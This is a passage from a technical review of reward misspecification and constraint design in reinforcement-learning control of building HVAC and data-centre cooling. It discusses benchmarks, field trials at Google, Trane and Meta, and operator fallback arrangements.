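Li and Zhang trained SAC, the standard learner for this benchmark, on a July day with outdoor temperatures of 15–20°C. They also tried a policy that needs no learning, holding both settings at their minimum all day. None of these controllers caused any comfort violations:

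| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Existing schedule | $41.27 |
| SAC, standard training | $37.18 |
| SAC, without the schedule's data | $35.57 |
| Lowest settings all day | $35.51 |

The constant policy cost less than the standard learner, emitted less carbon and was just as comfortable, so it scored higher on the written objective. The learner's extra $1.67 therefore resulted from a training failure. Standard training starts by giving the learner 1,440 examples from the existing schedule, which heats the water to 77°C during working hours, although 37°C was enough that day. Leaving those examples out removed 96% of the gap.

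The audit also found a genuine specification error. The learner discounts future rewards by 0.99 per step, but sbsim supplies its own discount of 0.9, and the software multiplies the two:

0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891

A common measure of how far ahead a learner plans is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With five-minute steps, a γ of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or 8.3 hours, while a γ of 0.891 gives about nine steps, or 46 minutes. A cold room two hours from now should count 79% as much as a cold room now, but at 0.891 it counts only 6% as much. Even a controller that optimised this objective perfectly would often start heating too late on a winter morning.

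Correcting the discount factor raised the cost on the July day only from $37.18 to $37.41, because the best policy was to hold the lowest settings, which required no planning. When Li and Zhang also doubled the weight on comfort, the learner began preheating and the cost rose to $38.49, since a longer horizon helps a controller pursue its objective whether or not that saves energy.

The day was also too easy to reveal a badly chosen comfort weight. Li and Zhang cut the weight to 0.05 and still saw no violations. Electricity for equipment that the controller could not switch off made up nearly all of the minimum cost, so no controller could save much. Li and Zhang recommend that researchers always report the result of holding the controls at their lowest settings.

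The existing schedule is also a weak baseline. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues averaged a learned controller's actions over each week of a two-week test and applied the averages as constant settings. These settings earned a higher total reward than the schedule in all four test periods from August to November, but total reward does not show how comfort changed.

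### Empty rooms and abandoned rooms

The sbsim simulator gives an empty zone a perfect comfort score, whatever its temperature. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a deliberate rule, which is a sensible trade-off if the zone is truly empty. But without occupancy data, the simulator generates random arrivals and departures on workdays and assumes that nobody comes in at weekends. A controller scored this way in a real office would incur no penalty for leaving someone cold on a Saturday. This is a specification error, and the direct fix is to use data from motion sensors, badge swipes or similar sources, as Goldfeder and colleagues suggest.

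The formula printed in Li and Zhang's paper also contains a mistake. The occupancy factor multiplies only part of the expression for cold rooms, so a cold, empty room would get the maximum penalty. The simulator evidently follows the stated rule, since they describe comfort as perfect in empty hours.

A more serious problem is that the comfort penalty rises smoothly as a room leaves its temperature band, but levels off once conditions are intolerable. With the default weights, making every room intolerable adds at most 0.2 to the penalty per step, the same as using an extra 25% of the plant's capacity. If keeping people comfortable on a cold day takes more than that extra 25%, a perfect optimiser would let the whole building go cold. This could not appear in the July test because comfort required no extra energy.

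Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues warn about high weights on energy and carbon. In their experiments, a combined weight of 0.6 or more could lead the agent to lower the water temperature. The zones then needed more air, and the fans later used much more electricity. Li and Zhang report a default of 0.8. By the test above, though, the weights alone cannot explain the wasted electricity. A perfect optimiser with a long enough horizon would account for the fans' later consumption, so poor training or the short horizon is a likelier cause.

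A contest that uses the same simulator has changed much of this. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) raises the comfort weight to 0.6 and gives energy cost and carbon 0.2 each. The comfort penalty is now linear up to 5°C outside the band and quadratic beyond that, with no maximum. It also weights each zone by its number of occupants, so a crowded cold room can dominate the score. Entrants must control six unseen buildings in five unseen climates for 30 days each, so a day that needs no control matters much less.

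The contest closes in January 2027, so no final results yet show whether the changes work. An empty building with its plant idle still gets the maximum score, which is zero. In one 30-day run, 95 of the 8,640 steps scored exactly zero, and in all 95 the building was empty and the plant idle.

### When comfort violations paid off

An older case comes from Sinergym, the toolkit whose reward several later studies copied. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) trained three algorithms in a simulated office and a simulated two-zone data centre. The reward gave equal weight to power use and degrees outside a temperature band.

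In the data centre, where the temperature band was 18–27°C, the learned controller TD3 scored higher than rule-based control in all three climates. It used much less power but let the temperature leave the band more often, a combination the researchers called "profitable for the agent". In the hot climate, where they examined temperatures closely, the temperature under TD3 always stayed less than 0.7°C above the upper limit.

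The formula does not reward a safety margin, and the simulated weather varied randomly, so even a perfect optimiser would run close to 27°C and sometimes exceed it. The small overshoot is a reasonable trade-off if 27°C was a preference, but if it was a safety limit, the objective was misspecified because it let the controller exceed the limit to save power.

In the office, SAC let temperatures stray further from the comfort band, up to 2.4°C below it and 1.6°C above it. The researchers attributed the low temperatures to SAC adapting poorly when the band changed for the summer. Rule-based control scored higher than every learned controller on the same reward, so this was a training failure.

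The team then tried comfort weights of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. More weight on comfort generally reduced violations, with the largest improvement between 25% and 50%. Going beyond 75% sometimes brought no further gain, apparently because the equipment had reached its physical limit. Better comfort sometimes took almost no extra power in the office, but it usually took extra power in the data centre.

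The paper also mislabels these weights. In its reward formula, ω is the weight on power, but the experiment's description uses ω = 1 for a controller that considers only comfort. Anyone who used the formula with ω = 1 would train a controller that ignores comfort. The results follow the expected pattern, so the error is probably only in the text.

Later work has kept the same form of reward. *ADAPT* (2026) uses Sinergym's official weighted sum for the same data centre, and Ziadi and colleagues call the linear temperature penalty a standard choice. A standard reward makes results easier to compare, but every study that copies this one repeats its lack of a safety margin. One precaution is to repeat an experiment under different rewards. Biemann and colleagues did this, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues.

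### Comfort measured in the wrong place

The comfort reward in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) used the wrong temperature. It measured how close the supply air was to the building's preferred temperature, but supply air can warm a room only while it is hotter than the room. If the preferred temperature is 22°C, a controller that perfectly optimised this reward would supply air at 22°C, and a room losing heat through its walls would stay colder than that unless it had another heater. Scoring the room temperature instead would fix the error.

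Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) had a more extreme version of this problem in *PIRS*. They wanted to reward a controller for keeping PMV near zero in CityLearn, a simulator for groups of buildings with batteries. Their version of CityLearn did not provide indoor temperature, so they used outdoor temperature instead. The controller cannot change the weather, so all its actions earn the same comfort reward, and a perfect optimiser would ignore comfort.

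They acknowledge that the outdoor temperature is only a proxy. They argue that their comparison between comfort formulas remains valid because every learner used the same proxy. But if no action can affect the comfort term, the experiment cannot show which formula makes people more comfortable. They propose repeating the work in a simulator or building that provides indoor temperatures.

The same experiment includes a clear training failure. A controller rewarded only for low electricity use consumed 20% more electricity than the rule-based controller. With no competing goal such as comfort, a perfect optimiser would have used no more electricity than the rule-based controller. Zaregarizi and Yavari had deliberately limited training to 50,000 steps, or about 5.7 simulated years.

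### Rewarding a closed valve

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, avoided a specification error in a controller for hotel cooling. The controller sets the valves that admit chilled water to each unit. One part of the reward compares energy use E with a target T:

if E is at or above T: −α × (E − T)
if E is below T: +β × (T − E)

A positive β rewards the controller for using less energy than the energy target. A closed valve uses the least energy, so the controller can earn a reward at every step by keeping the valve closed while the room gets hotter. The comfort penalty cannot always prevent this, because it stops growing once the room is 2°C from its target temperature. The team therefore set β to zero.

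This removes the reward for a closed valve, but closing the valve may still score better when cooling uses a lot of energy. Comfort has a weight of 0.4 and energy 0.6, and α is normally 1.5. The comfort penalty is at most 0.4, while the energy penalty is 0.6 × 1.5 × (E − T). If cooling the room would put E more than about 0.44 above the target T, on the formula's own scale, closing the valve results in a smaller penalty. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the software scales energy. Fan-coil units, the small units in individual rooms, avoid the problem because their reward omits the energy term.

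The controller has so far run only in shadow mode on 104 units, recommending valve positions that the building does not carry out. The energy meter also needs repair, so the team cannot yet calculate savings. The designer caught a bad incentive, but this case does not yet provide evidence of how the repaired reward performs in a hotel.

### Exploited simulators

Ali and colleagues first trained this controller in a simulator built from the hotels' records. The simulator predicted what would happen next by looking up similar moments in those records. The existing controls open a valve when a room is hot, so the records contain many hot rooms with open valves. As a result, the simulator behaved on some units as if opening the valve caused the heat.

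The simulator's energy predictions were also wrong. For 26 of the 45 units tested, predicted energy use fell when the valve opened and rose when it closed. A perfect optimiser in this simulator could appear to save energy by opening valves. A better reward would not have helped, because the objective was sound and the error was in the model.

The team first forced energy and valve position to move in the same direction, which reduced the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth. They later abandoned the simulator, and the current version learns from recorded actions and their results. In an early replay test, its valve positions differed by 49 to 90 percentage points from those set by the existing controls. The newer design penalizes large departures from the previous policy, but its results are not yet available.

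The sbsim paper *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) had warned about this risk, noting that RL agents are prone to learning false patterns from a simulator. One check is to run the trained controller in a different simulation. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) tested controllers in a more detailed version of the simulator used for training and measured how far their rewards fell. A large drop suggests that a controller relied on details of the first simulator, but the check cannot find errors that both versions share.

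It is not always clear from behaviour alone whether the simulator or the reward is at fault. In robotics, *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes undesired policies that are provably optimal in simulation, and traces them either to simulator flaws or to a reward that differs from the designer's intention. A perfect simulator would eliminate only the first problem.

### Heat borrowed from the end of a test

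A test can also reward a controller for delaying heating until after scoring stops. If a one-day test of the British home from the first section starts at 21°C and is allowed to end at 20°C, the controller can use 6.5 kWh of heat stored in the building. On a 5°C day, that is about 8% of the heat the home needs. The heating has to replace it the next day, but the test does not count that energy. Any perfect optimiser of the one-day score would therefore use the stored heat.

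A longer test reduces the distortion. Over 30 days, the same 6.5 kWh is about 0.3% of the total, so the problem affects the Smart Buildings Challenge much less than a one-day test. Another fix is to assign a value to the building's condition at the end. Ali and colleagues treat a time limit or a gap in the data as an interruption, so the learner still counts the rewards it expects afterwards. This works only as well as the learner can estimate those rewards.

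MPC has the same problem at the end of each planning horizon, as in the Brussels house, though frequent replanning reduces it.

### Less fresh air

Sbsim's original reward leaves out air quality. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest calculating a minimum outdoor airflow from an American ventilation standard:

minimum airflow = 5 × people + 0.06 × floor area

An office of 1,000 square feet with ten people needs 110 cubic feet per minute of airflow. The designer can add a penalty for low airflow or enforce the minimum separately. Enforcing it separately is safer, because energy savings can outweigh a capped penalty, as they can with the comfort penalty.

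Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated controller whose reward includes only the squared distance from 22°C, with no term for air quality. A separate part of the software overrides any action that would raise carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, so the controller cannot gain reward by making the air stale.

The Smart Buildings Challenge also sets limits outside the reward. Controllers may recirculate at most 70% of the air, and each zone's damper must stay at least 10% open. The organisers say these limits stop controllers from saving energy by shutting off all the air. But the minimum air pressure applies only while an air handler is running, and the controller can switch air handlers off. On a mild day when rooms stay comfortable without heating or cooling, the published reward seems to favour switching them off even with people inside. A minimum airflow for every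 occupied zone would prevent this.

### Rewards written by language models

Researchers have begun asking language models to write these formulas. *OccuReward* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to write reward formulas for controllers in CityLearn. In the first two rounds, the model received only energy goals. The third round added satisfaction scores for four groups of occupants and a measure of how unequal those scores were.

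When the controller had only energy goals, elderly women had a satisfaction score of 0.12 out of 1, while the other groups scored between 0.65 and 0.85. In the third round, elderly women scored 0.80 and the other groups scored 1.00. The controller's cost fell by 3.2% but was still higher than the cost under rule-based control.

The poor result in the first two rounds came from a specification error by the researchers. They had omitted the occupants from the language model's instructions and fixed the weight on equity at zero. A person following the same instructions would probably have written a similar reward.

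The improvement is also doubtful. The experiment used the same CityLearn buildings as *PIRS*, and Zaregarizi and Yavari say in that paper that indoor temperature was unavailable, so it is unclear what the satisfaction scores measured. They attribute the improvement to the new reward favoring the warmer rooms that elderly women needed, but the range they give for this group is 21.3–23.8°C, cooler than the simulator's usual 25–26°C.

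*OccuReward* also mentions earlier building experiments in which rewards written by language models rose while energy performance got worse. That would be a direct example of misspecification, but the source it cites is Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, which cannot contain such an experiment.

Better evidence comes from outside buildings. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards that language models wrote in a single attempt, mainly for small grid-world tasks. The two main problems were reward flooding, in which extra rewards for intermediate steps apparently drown out the main goal, and misunderstandings of what the software's variables meant. The second could easily occur in a building, where "supply temperature" may refer to air or water. As a remedy, the team showed the language model diagnostics from training and let it revise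 the reward.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that results from LLM-written reward functions varied widely and that the average candidate failed. Its system therefore generates many candidates and picks the best, using performance measures it derives from a written description of the task. If that description leaves out fresh air or compressor starts, the measures may leave them out too.

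### Simulations and real buildings

All the clear cases above come from simulations or design work. The occupied house in Indiana, which was colder under RL, may be a field example, but a poor model or a deliberate trade-off could also explain the result. Field trials have been few and short, so the lack of clear field cases does not show that the problem is rare.

Misspecification is also easy to overlook because field trials often measure comfort with the same formula that the controller optimises. The results therefore don't cover anything the formula leaves out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For a building, these could include complaints, carbon dioxide levels, compressor starts and temperatures in rooms without a thermostat.

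Many errors probably never become public because engineers fix them first. Ali and colleagues mention in passing that their tests caught, before the controller went into service, a reward that arrived one step too early. A company that finds such an error in a customer's building has even less reason to publish it.

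## Chiller plants and data centres: energy as the objective, temperature limits as constraints

A data centre can have a simpler objective than a home. Servers have no comfort preferences, so designers often minimise energy use alone and set limits on temperature, humidity, pressure and water flow. Large chiller plants for ordinary buildings can work the same way, because they only have to deliver water that is cold enough. Designers then don't have to decide how much electricity a degree of discomfort is worth, but the limits have to cover every other requirement.

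### What changes when servers replace people

Servers draw in cool air from a "cold aisle" in front of them and blow hot air into a "hot aisle" behind. The inlet temperature matters most. The service agreement in Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) requires inlet air between 18°C and 27°C and relative humidity between 30% and 60%. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives wider limits of 18–30°C and 13–80% for most of the company's data centres. The limits are partly a business decision, and looser ones leave a controller more room to save energy.

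Cooling demand is relatively stable in Google's data centres, according to Luo and colleagues, while in commercial buildings it changes with occupancy. The steadier load makes demand in data centres easier to predict, but failures there cost more. Zhang and colleagues cite survey results in which nearly 20% of high-impact outages caused losses of more than $1 million.

Failures also develop much faster than in a house. Suppose a server room contains 2,000 m³ of air and its servers give off 600 kW. If all cooling stopped and only the air absorbed that heat, the air would warm by 1°C every four seconds. Racks, walls and floors absorb heat too, but even if they made the room's heat capacity ten times larger, the temperature would rise by 7.5°C in five minutes, a typical interval between a learned controller's decisions.

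Saving energy requires balancing the power used by fans, pumps and chillers. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so at 90% speed it needs 73% of its full-speed power. With less air, however, the cooling units need more water or colder water to remove the same heat, so the pumps and chillers may use more power.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best RL controller made the chilled water colder than the existing rules did. The chillers used more power, but the fans and pumps used so much less that total cooling energy fell by 4.09%. A controller that adjusted only the air units saved 3.08%. These results come from a digital twin, a simulation fitted to a real site's records, although the paper's abstract reads as if they came from a working data centre. The twin's average error in predicting the plant's power was 1.86%, larger than the gap between the two controllers, so their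 ranking could be different in a real plant.

### How the Google and Trane controller chose an action

Luo and colleagues' 2022 paper remains one of the most detailed public accounts of an energy-only objective in real plants. The reward was

r_t = −(energy used by the chiller plant during five-minute step t)

The controller used 50 sensor readings and chose 12 settings, including the chilled-water temperature, the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings with set limits would reach. For every prediction, the software calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ across the ten networks.

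Each decision had four steps:

1. The software generated combinations of settings that satisfied every limit on the settings themselves, such as 40–52°F for a chiller's water temperature.
2. It discarded any combination that might push a sensor reading past its limit u. For an upper limit, a combination survived only if μ + σ ≤ u.
3. In 95% of decisions, it chose the survivor with the lowest μ + σ for energy, which favoured savings the networks agreed on.
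4. In the other 5%, it chose randomly, favouring survivors with a low μ − σ for energy. These were promising actions about which the networks disagreed, so trying them provided useful data.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with a predicted maximum of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, because the sum is 44.9°F. One with a predicted maximum of 44.4°F and a standard deviation of 0.8°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F. This margin reflects only disagreement among the networks, so if all ten learned the same error from the same records, the standard deviation would be small and a harmful action could pass.

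### Why the designers avoided penalty weights

A soft constraint with a penalty would have suited the plants, which could tolerate small violations of the sensor limits, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran them. They couldn't guarantee a hard constraint either, because the controller can't be certain of future readings. The filter was a compromise that keeps the plant within its limits if the predictions are right.

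With a filter, unlike a penalty weight, an engineer can change a limit without retraining the networks, because they predict temperatures and flows rather than penalties. But the filter treats a combination 0.1°F over the limit the same as one 5°F over. If every combination fails, the controller has to give up control, whereas MPC with a slack variable can choose the least bad one.

Later work also supports handling limits outside the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first imitated existing behaviour and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This controller produced far fewer temperature violations than one with penalties in its reward, and still saved substantial power.

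### The two live tests

Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites, a plant that cooled several university buildings and a plant that cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based sequence ran on alternate days. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based sequence at one site and 13% less at the other.

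This design is much better than comparing one year with the next, since both controllers faced similar weather and used the same equipment. The baseline was also reasonably strong because Trane had already tuned its rules. But the tests took place mainly between seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines ran near full capacity and the controller had fewer choices. Savings over a full year in a hot climate might therefore be smaller. Savings at one site grew during the test, and the researchers suggest that more training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain the increase.

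The reward and the reported savings cover only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water reduces the chiller's work but may make the fans inside the buildings run harder, and the plant's energy total excludes those fans. Limits on water temperature reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### Eighty-three limits

The controller had 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never needed to write every rule as an inequality. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through nested minimums and maximums.

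Some limits contradicted each other, so in some cycles no combination passed the filter, and the team had to find the conflicting limits and correct them with Trane. Engineers also found cases where the old sequence took useful actions that the limits prohibited for the learned controller, and Trane agreed to relax those limits. A few limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

These were specification errors in the constraints rather than the reward. Most made the controller too cautious, which engineers notice because the controller stops working or saves less energy. A missing limit is harder to find because the controller runs normally and saves energy until something goes wrong.

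The team also used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, leaving the other settings to the learned controller. To prevent short cycling, a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so their predictions could not show whether the remaining chillers would be enough for the next two hours after one was switched off. The 9% and 13% savings come from the rules and the learned controller together.

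The controller also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated thermometer. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit applied, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. If the pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have broken the real limit without anyone seeing a violation.

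### Google's data centres from 2016 to 2018

The controller grew out of earlier work in Google's own data centres. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended settings for staff to apply. Operators said applying the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could act by itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version. Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best ones to the site. The improvement rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, even though the team had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range for safety.

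These are the company's own figures, and they compare performance with the period before AI control, so changes in equipment, weather or load could explain part of the gain. Google also measured power per unit of cooling delivered. This can improve even when a plant produces more cooling than its servers need, so total energy use would be a better check.

Whether this system used RL is debatable. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own RL algorithm, which is close to MPC, as similar to it.

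Another Google team worked on the server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled fan speeds and water valves in dozens of air-handling units. Their controller spent three hours making small random changes within a safe range, fitted a linear model to the results and then used MPC, planning again every 30 seconds. They describe it as both MPC and model-based RL. The objective was

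cost = Σ q × (reading − target)² + Σ r × (control − minimum)²

The readings were air temperatures and pressures, and the controls were fan speeds and valve openings. Each control had a maximum change per step because large changes may wear out the hardware. Server safety was represented only by the temperature target. A cold aisle that was half a degree too cool added the same penalty as one that was half a degree too warm, although only excess heat could harm servers.

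The saving measured by a controller's written objective can be much larger than the saving in dollars. When Lazic and colleagues gave their controller the same kind of target as the existing PID loops, the controls' part of the quadratic cost fell by 18%, but the dollar cost fell by only 6%. A version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly cut the dollar cost by about 9%. These comparisons used about a day of operation for each new controller and a week for the PID loops. The PID loops were cheaper when both the water temperature and the server load were low.

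### Learned controllers in working data centres since 2021

In 2021 Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region, using an RL controller to set the airflow. The data centres there use outdoor air for cooling and add a water mist when the air is too hot or dry, so reducing airflow saves both fan power and water. The existing control loops kept temperature and humidity within their limits.

Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator. Meta (2022) had explained that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power. The company reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, but does not explain how it calculated them. By the cube rule, a 20% saving in fan energy requires only about 7% less airflow. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

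Offline RL avoids the simulator by learning from a fixed set of past records, without trying actions during training. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. Training discouraged actions far from those in the records, because value estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable. In 2024 the resulting controllers ran for over 2,000 hours in total.

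Unlike Luo and colleagues, they put the temperature limits into the reward:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − L_max))

Here f is each unit's fan speed, o its valve opening, L the temperature of the air leaving it and L_max the limit for that air. T is each cold-aisle temperature, with a limit of 25°C, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. The penalty on one aisle reading, before weighting, is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. Because the penalty starts to rise below the limit, the controller has an incentive to keep a safety margin. The standard Sinergym reward doesn't provide this incentive.

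Zhan and colleagues set each weight so that its term averaged 1 in the historical records. If the old controls kept the aisles well below 25°C, the average penalty was small and its weight became large. The exact value seemed to matter little. Multiplying β₂ by 5 or 10 in a 22-server testbed caused no violations and changed energy use only slightly, though each test lasted just six hours.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14–21% with no violations. These percentages are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy to the servers' energy. With all units under RL control, this ratio fell from 4.32% to 3.40% in one room and from 6.04% to 4.85% in the other, a saving of about 1% of server energy. They say that cooling typically uses 30–40% of a data centre's energy. If that was true here and servers used the rest, the saving was 1–3% of all cooling energy. They did not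 report the chillers' energy, but the chilled-water temperature and pump speed stayed about the same, so the controller probably did not just shift work to the chillers.

The largest saving rests on a weak comparison of 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours in May. In a better test, the RL controller ran on four units for two weeks in June, and the old PID control ran for the next two weeks. The RL controller used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

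The testbed also showed that simulation results can mislead. *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported about 11% lower cooling costs in simulation. On the testbed, the same algorithm used little energy but did poorly at keeping the cold aisle below its temperature limit.

| Controller | Method | Tested in | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
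| Gamble and Gao | Probably RL | Several Google data centres | 12%, later about 30%, in power per unit of cooling |
| Lazic and colleagues | MPC with a learned model | One large data centre | About 9% of server-floor cooling costs |
| Luo and colleagues | RL | Two building chiller plants | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
| Meta | RL trained in a simulator | One data-centre region | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water |
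| Zhan and colleagues | Offline RL | Two server rooms | 14–21% of air-unit energy per unit of server energy |
| Zhang and colleagues | RL | Digital twin | 4.09% of cooling energy |

These savings cannot be ranked because each is a percentage of a different quantity. None of the reports describes measurement by an outside party. University researchers led the study by Zhan and colleagues, but employees of a company that helped fund it were co-authors.

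Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from simulations or existing records. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Some recent work concerns liquid cooling, in which piped liquid carries heat away from the chips. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a benchmark for RL controllers based on a digital twin of the cooling system of the American supercomputer Frontier. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses Frontier's operating records to study small changes in water temperature and flow within fixed safety limits. Companies are also starting new trials. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes one, due to start in July 2026, in which AI will predict the servers' thermal state and adjust the cooling to match.

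### Operator takeover and automatic fallback

Operators at Google's data centres can switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time. The software makes the transfer gradually, because a sudden change in settings could disturb the plant. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. The local control system also checks every command against its own limits, so a mistake in the cloud software reaches the equipment only if it passes this check.

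In Luo and colleagues' plants, the manual switches and automatic fallback described in the first section returned control to the built-in sequence. The team sometimes discovered faulty sensor data only because control had switched from the learned controller to this sequence. The paper describes no specific objections to the controller's recommendations.

Predictive controllers also need a fallback for failed calculations. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) simulates a two-layer MPC system that uses the upper layer's plan if the lower layer, which makes the short-term decisions, cannot find a solution.

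The data centre operator in Zhan and colleagues' study limited the risk differently. It first let the RL controller run only four of the ten or eleven cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them. The old PID controllers ran the rest, so a bad policy could have affected only part of the room.

Zhang and colleagues propose having an expert check actions before the plant carries them out. Their digital twin tests actions from several controllers, replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe setting and picks the best. The expert can then approve that action, change it or choose a more cautious controller. This could work during a trial or for infrequent decisions, but Google's operators had already found it tiring to apply recommendations by hand.

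Luo and colleagues' controller learned very little from periods of fallback because the team left data from the built-in sequence out of its training. They had about ten times as much of this data as data from the learned controller, but the fixed rules made nearly the same choices under the same conditions, so the networks learned to predict energy use from weather and load without using the settings. Lazic and colleagues had a similar problem when a model fitted to a week of PID records led to 7% higher control costs than one fitted to three hours of random changes.

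The reward also had no term for losing control, so the controller had no direct incentive to avoid a takeover and no incentive to resist one. Engineers had to find the cause of a takeover and change the limits, the data or the software.

In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation, most operators said they would trust a properly trained AI system to analyse sensor data but not to decide equipment settings. Uptime Institute (2026) reports a similar preference for lower-risk uses over autonomous control. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Uptime Institute, 2026) describes a risk that staff may lose skills as AI makes more operational decisions. The built-in rules can take over without a skilled person, but someone still has to diagnose the fault, and may have to run the plant by hand if the rules also fail.

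### Water, server reliability and spare capacity

Evaporating one cubic metre of water removes roughly 680 kWh of heat. An air-cooled chiller with a coefficient of performance of 5 would need 136 kWh of electricity to do the same. A controller that minimises only electricity use will therefore always use evaporation when both options are available. Adding the price of water to the objective may not change this, because the electricity costs about €20 at €0.15 per kWh, while the water might cost €4. Where water is scarce, a data centre probably needs a separate limit on water use.

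Luo and colleagues' reward leaves out the water that cooling towers evaporate. Lazic and colleagues penalize water use, but they count the chilled water flowing through the air-handling units, not water lost by evaporation. Meta's controller saved both energy and water because it reduced how much air needed treatment. A controller that chooses between evaporation and a compressor would have to use more water to save energy, or more energy to save water.

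Temperature limits are also only a proxy for server reliability. Under a plain upper limit of 27°C, a controller incurs no penalty for a year at 26.9°C, even if that harms the hardware. The evidence so far gives no sign of harm, and Zhan and colleagues' controller made the cold aisles slightly cooler and the hot-aisle temperatures more uniform. But their study, like those by Meta and by Lazic and colleagues, reports temperatures, not server failures. Failures are rare, so detecting a small increase would take many servers and a long test.

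The servers' own fans create another gap, because they may speed up if the cooling units supply too little air, and their electricity counts as server energy. Zhan and colleagues' measure divides cooling energy by server energy, so faster server fans would make the cooling look more efficient. Their results don't suggest that this happened, but an objective based on the whole site's electricity would remove the incentive to supply too little air.

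Keeping spare capacity can conflict with saving energy. In Luo and colleagues' records, one chiller used less power than two at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), while two used less at 800 tons. At the lower load, a controller that only minimised energy would therefore run one chiller, with no other running if it failed. The team's hand-written rules based the decision partly on how many chillers were safe to run. The two goals can also agree. Operators learned from Google's earlier recommendation system to spread the cooling load across more equipment, which saved energy and probably also left each machine with spare capacity.

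A designer could include spare capacity directly by limiting how quickly the room would overheat after a failure:

time to limit = heat capacity × (limit − current temperature) / lost cooling power

With a heat capacity ten times that of its air alone, the 600 kW server room described earlier would take two minutes to warm from 24°C to 27°C after a complete loss of cooling, but only 40 seconds from 26°C. Luo, Lazic and Zhan and their colleagues do not include this time in their objectives. Requiring a minimum of, say, 90 seconds would stop a controller from saving energy by using up the time that backup equipment needs to start.

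## When and why occupants override

Smart thermostats have logged setpoint changes in thousands of homes over several years, but the logs don't include occupants' reasons for the changes. Researchers therefore usually assume that a person who turned up the heating was cold.

Most of the evidence about homes comes from Donate Your Data, a programme in which customers of the thermostat maker ecobee share anonymised records taken every five minutes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Ecobee Donate Your Data 1,000 homes in 2017* is a public extract covering single-family homes in four American states. Studies that use the programme share its biases. Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, studied 1,263 Californian households from the programme and note that participants tend to have newer, larger homes and higher incomes.

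### How soon people change a setting

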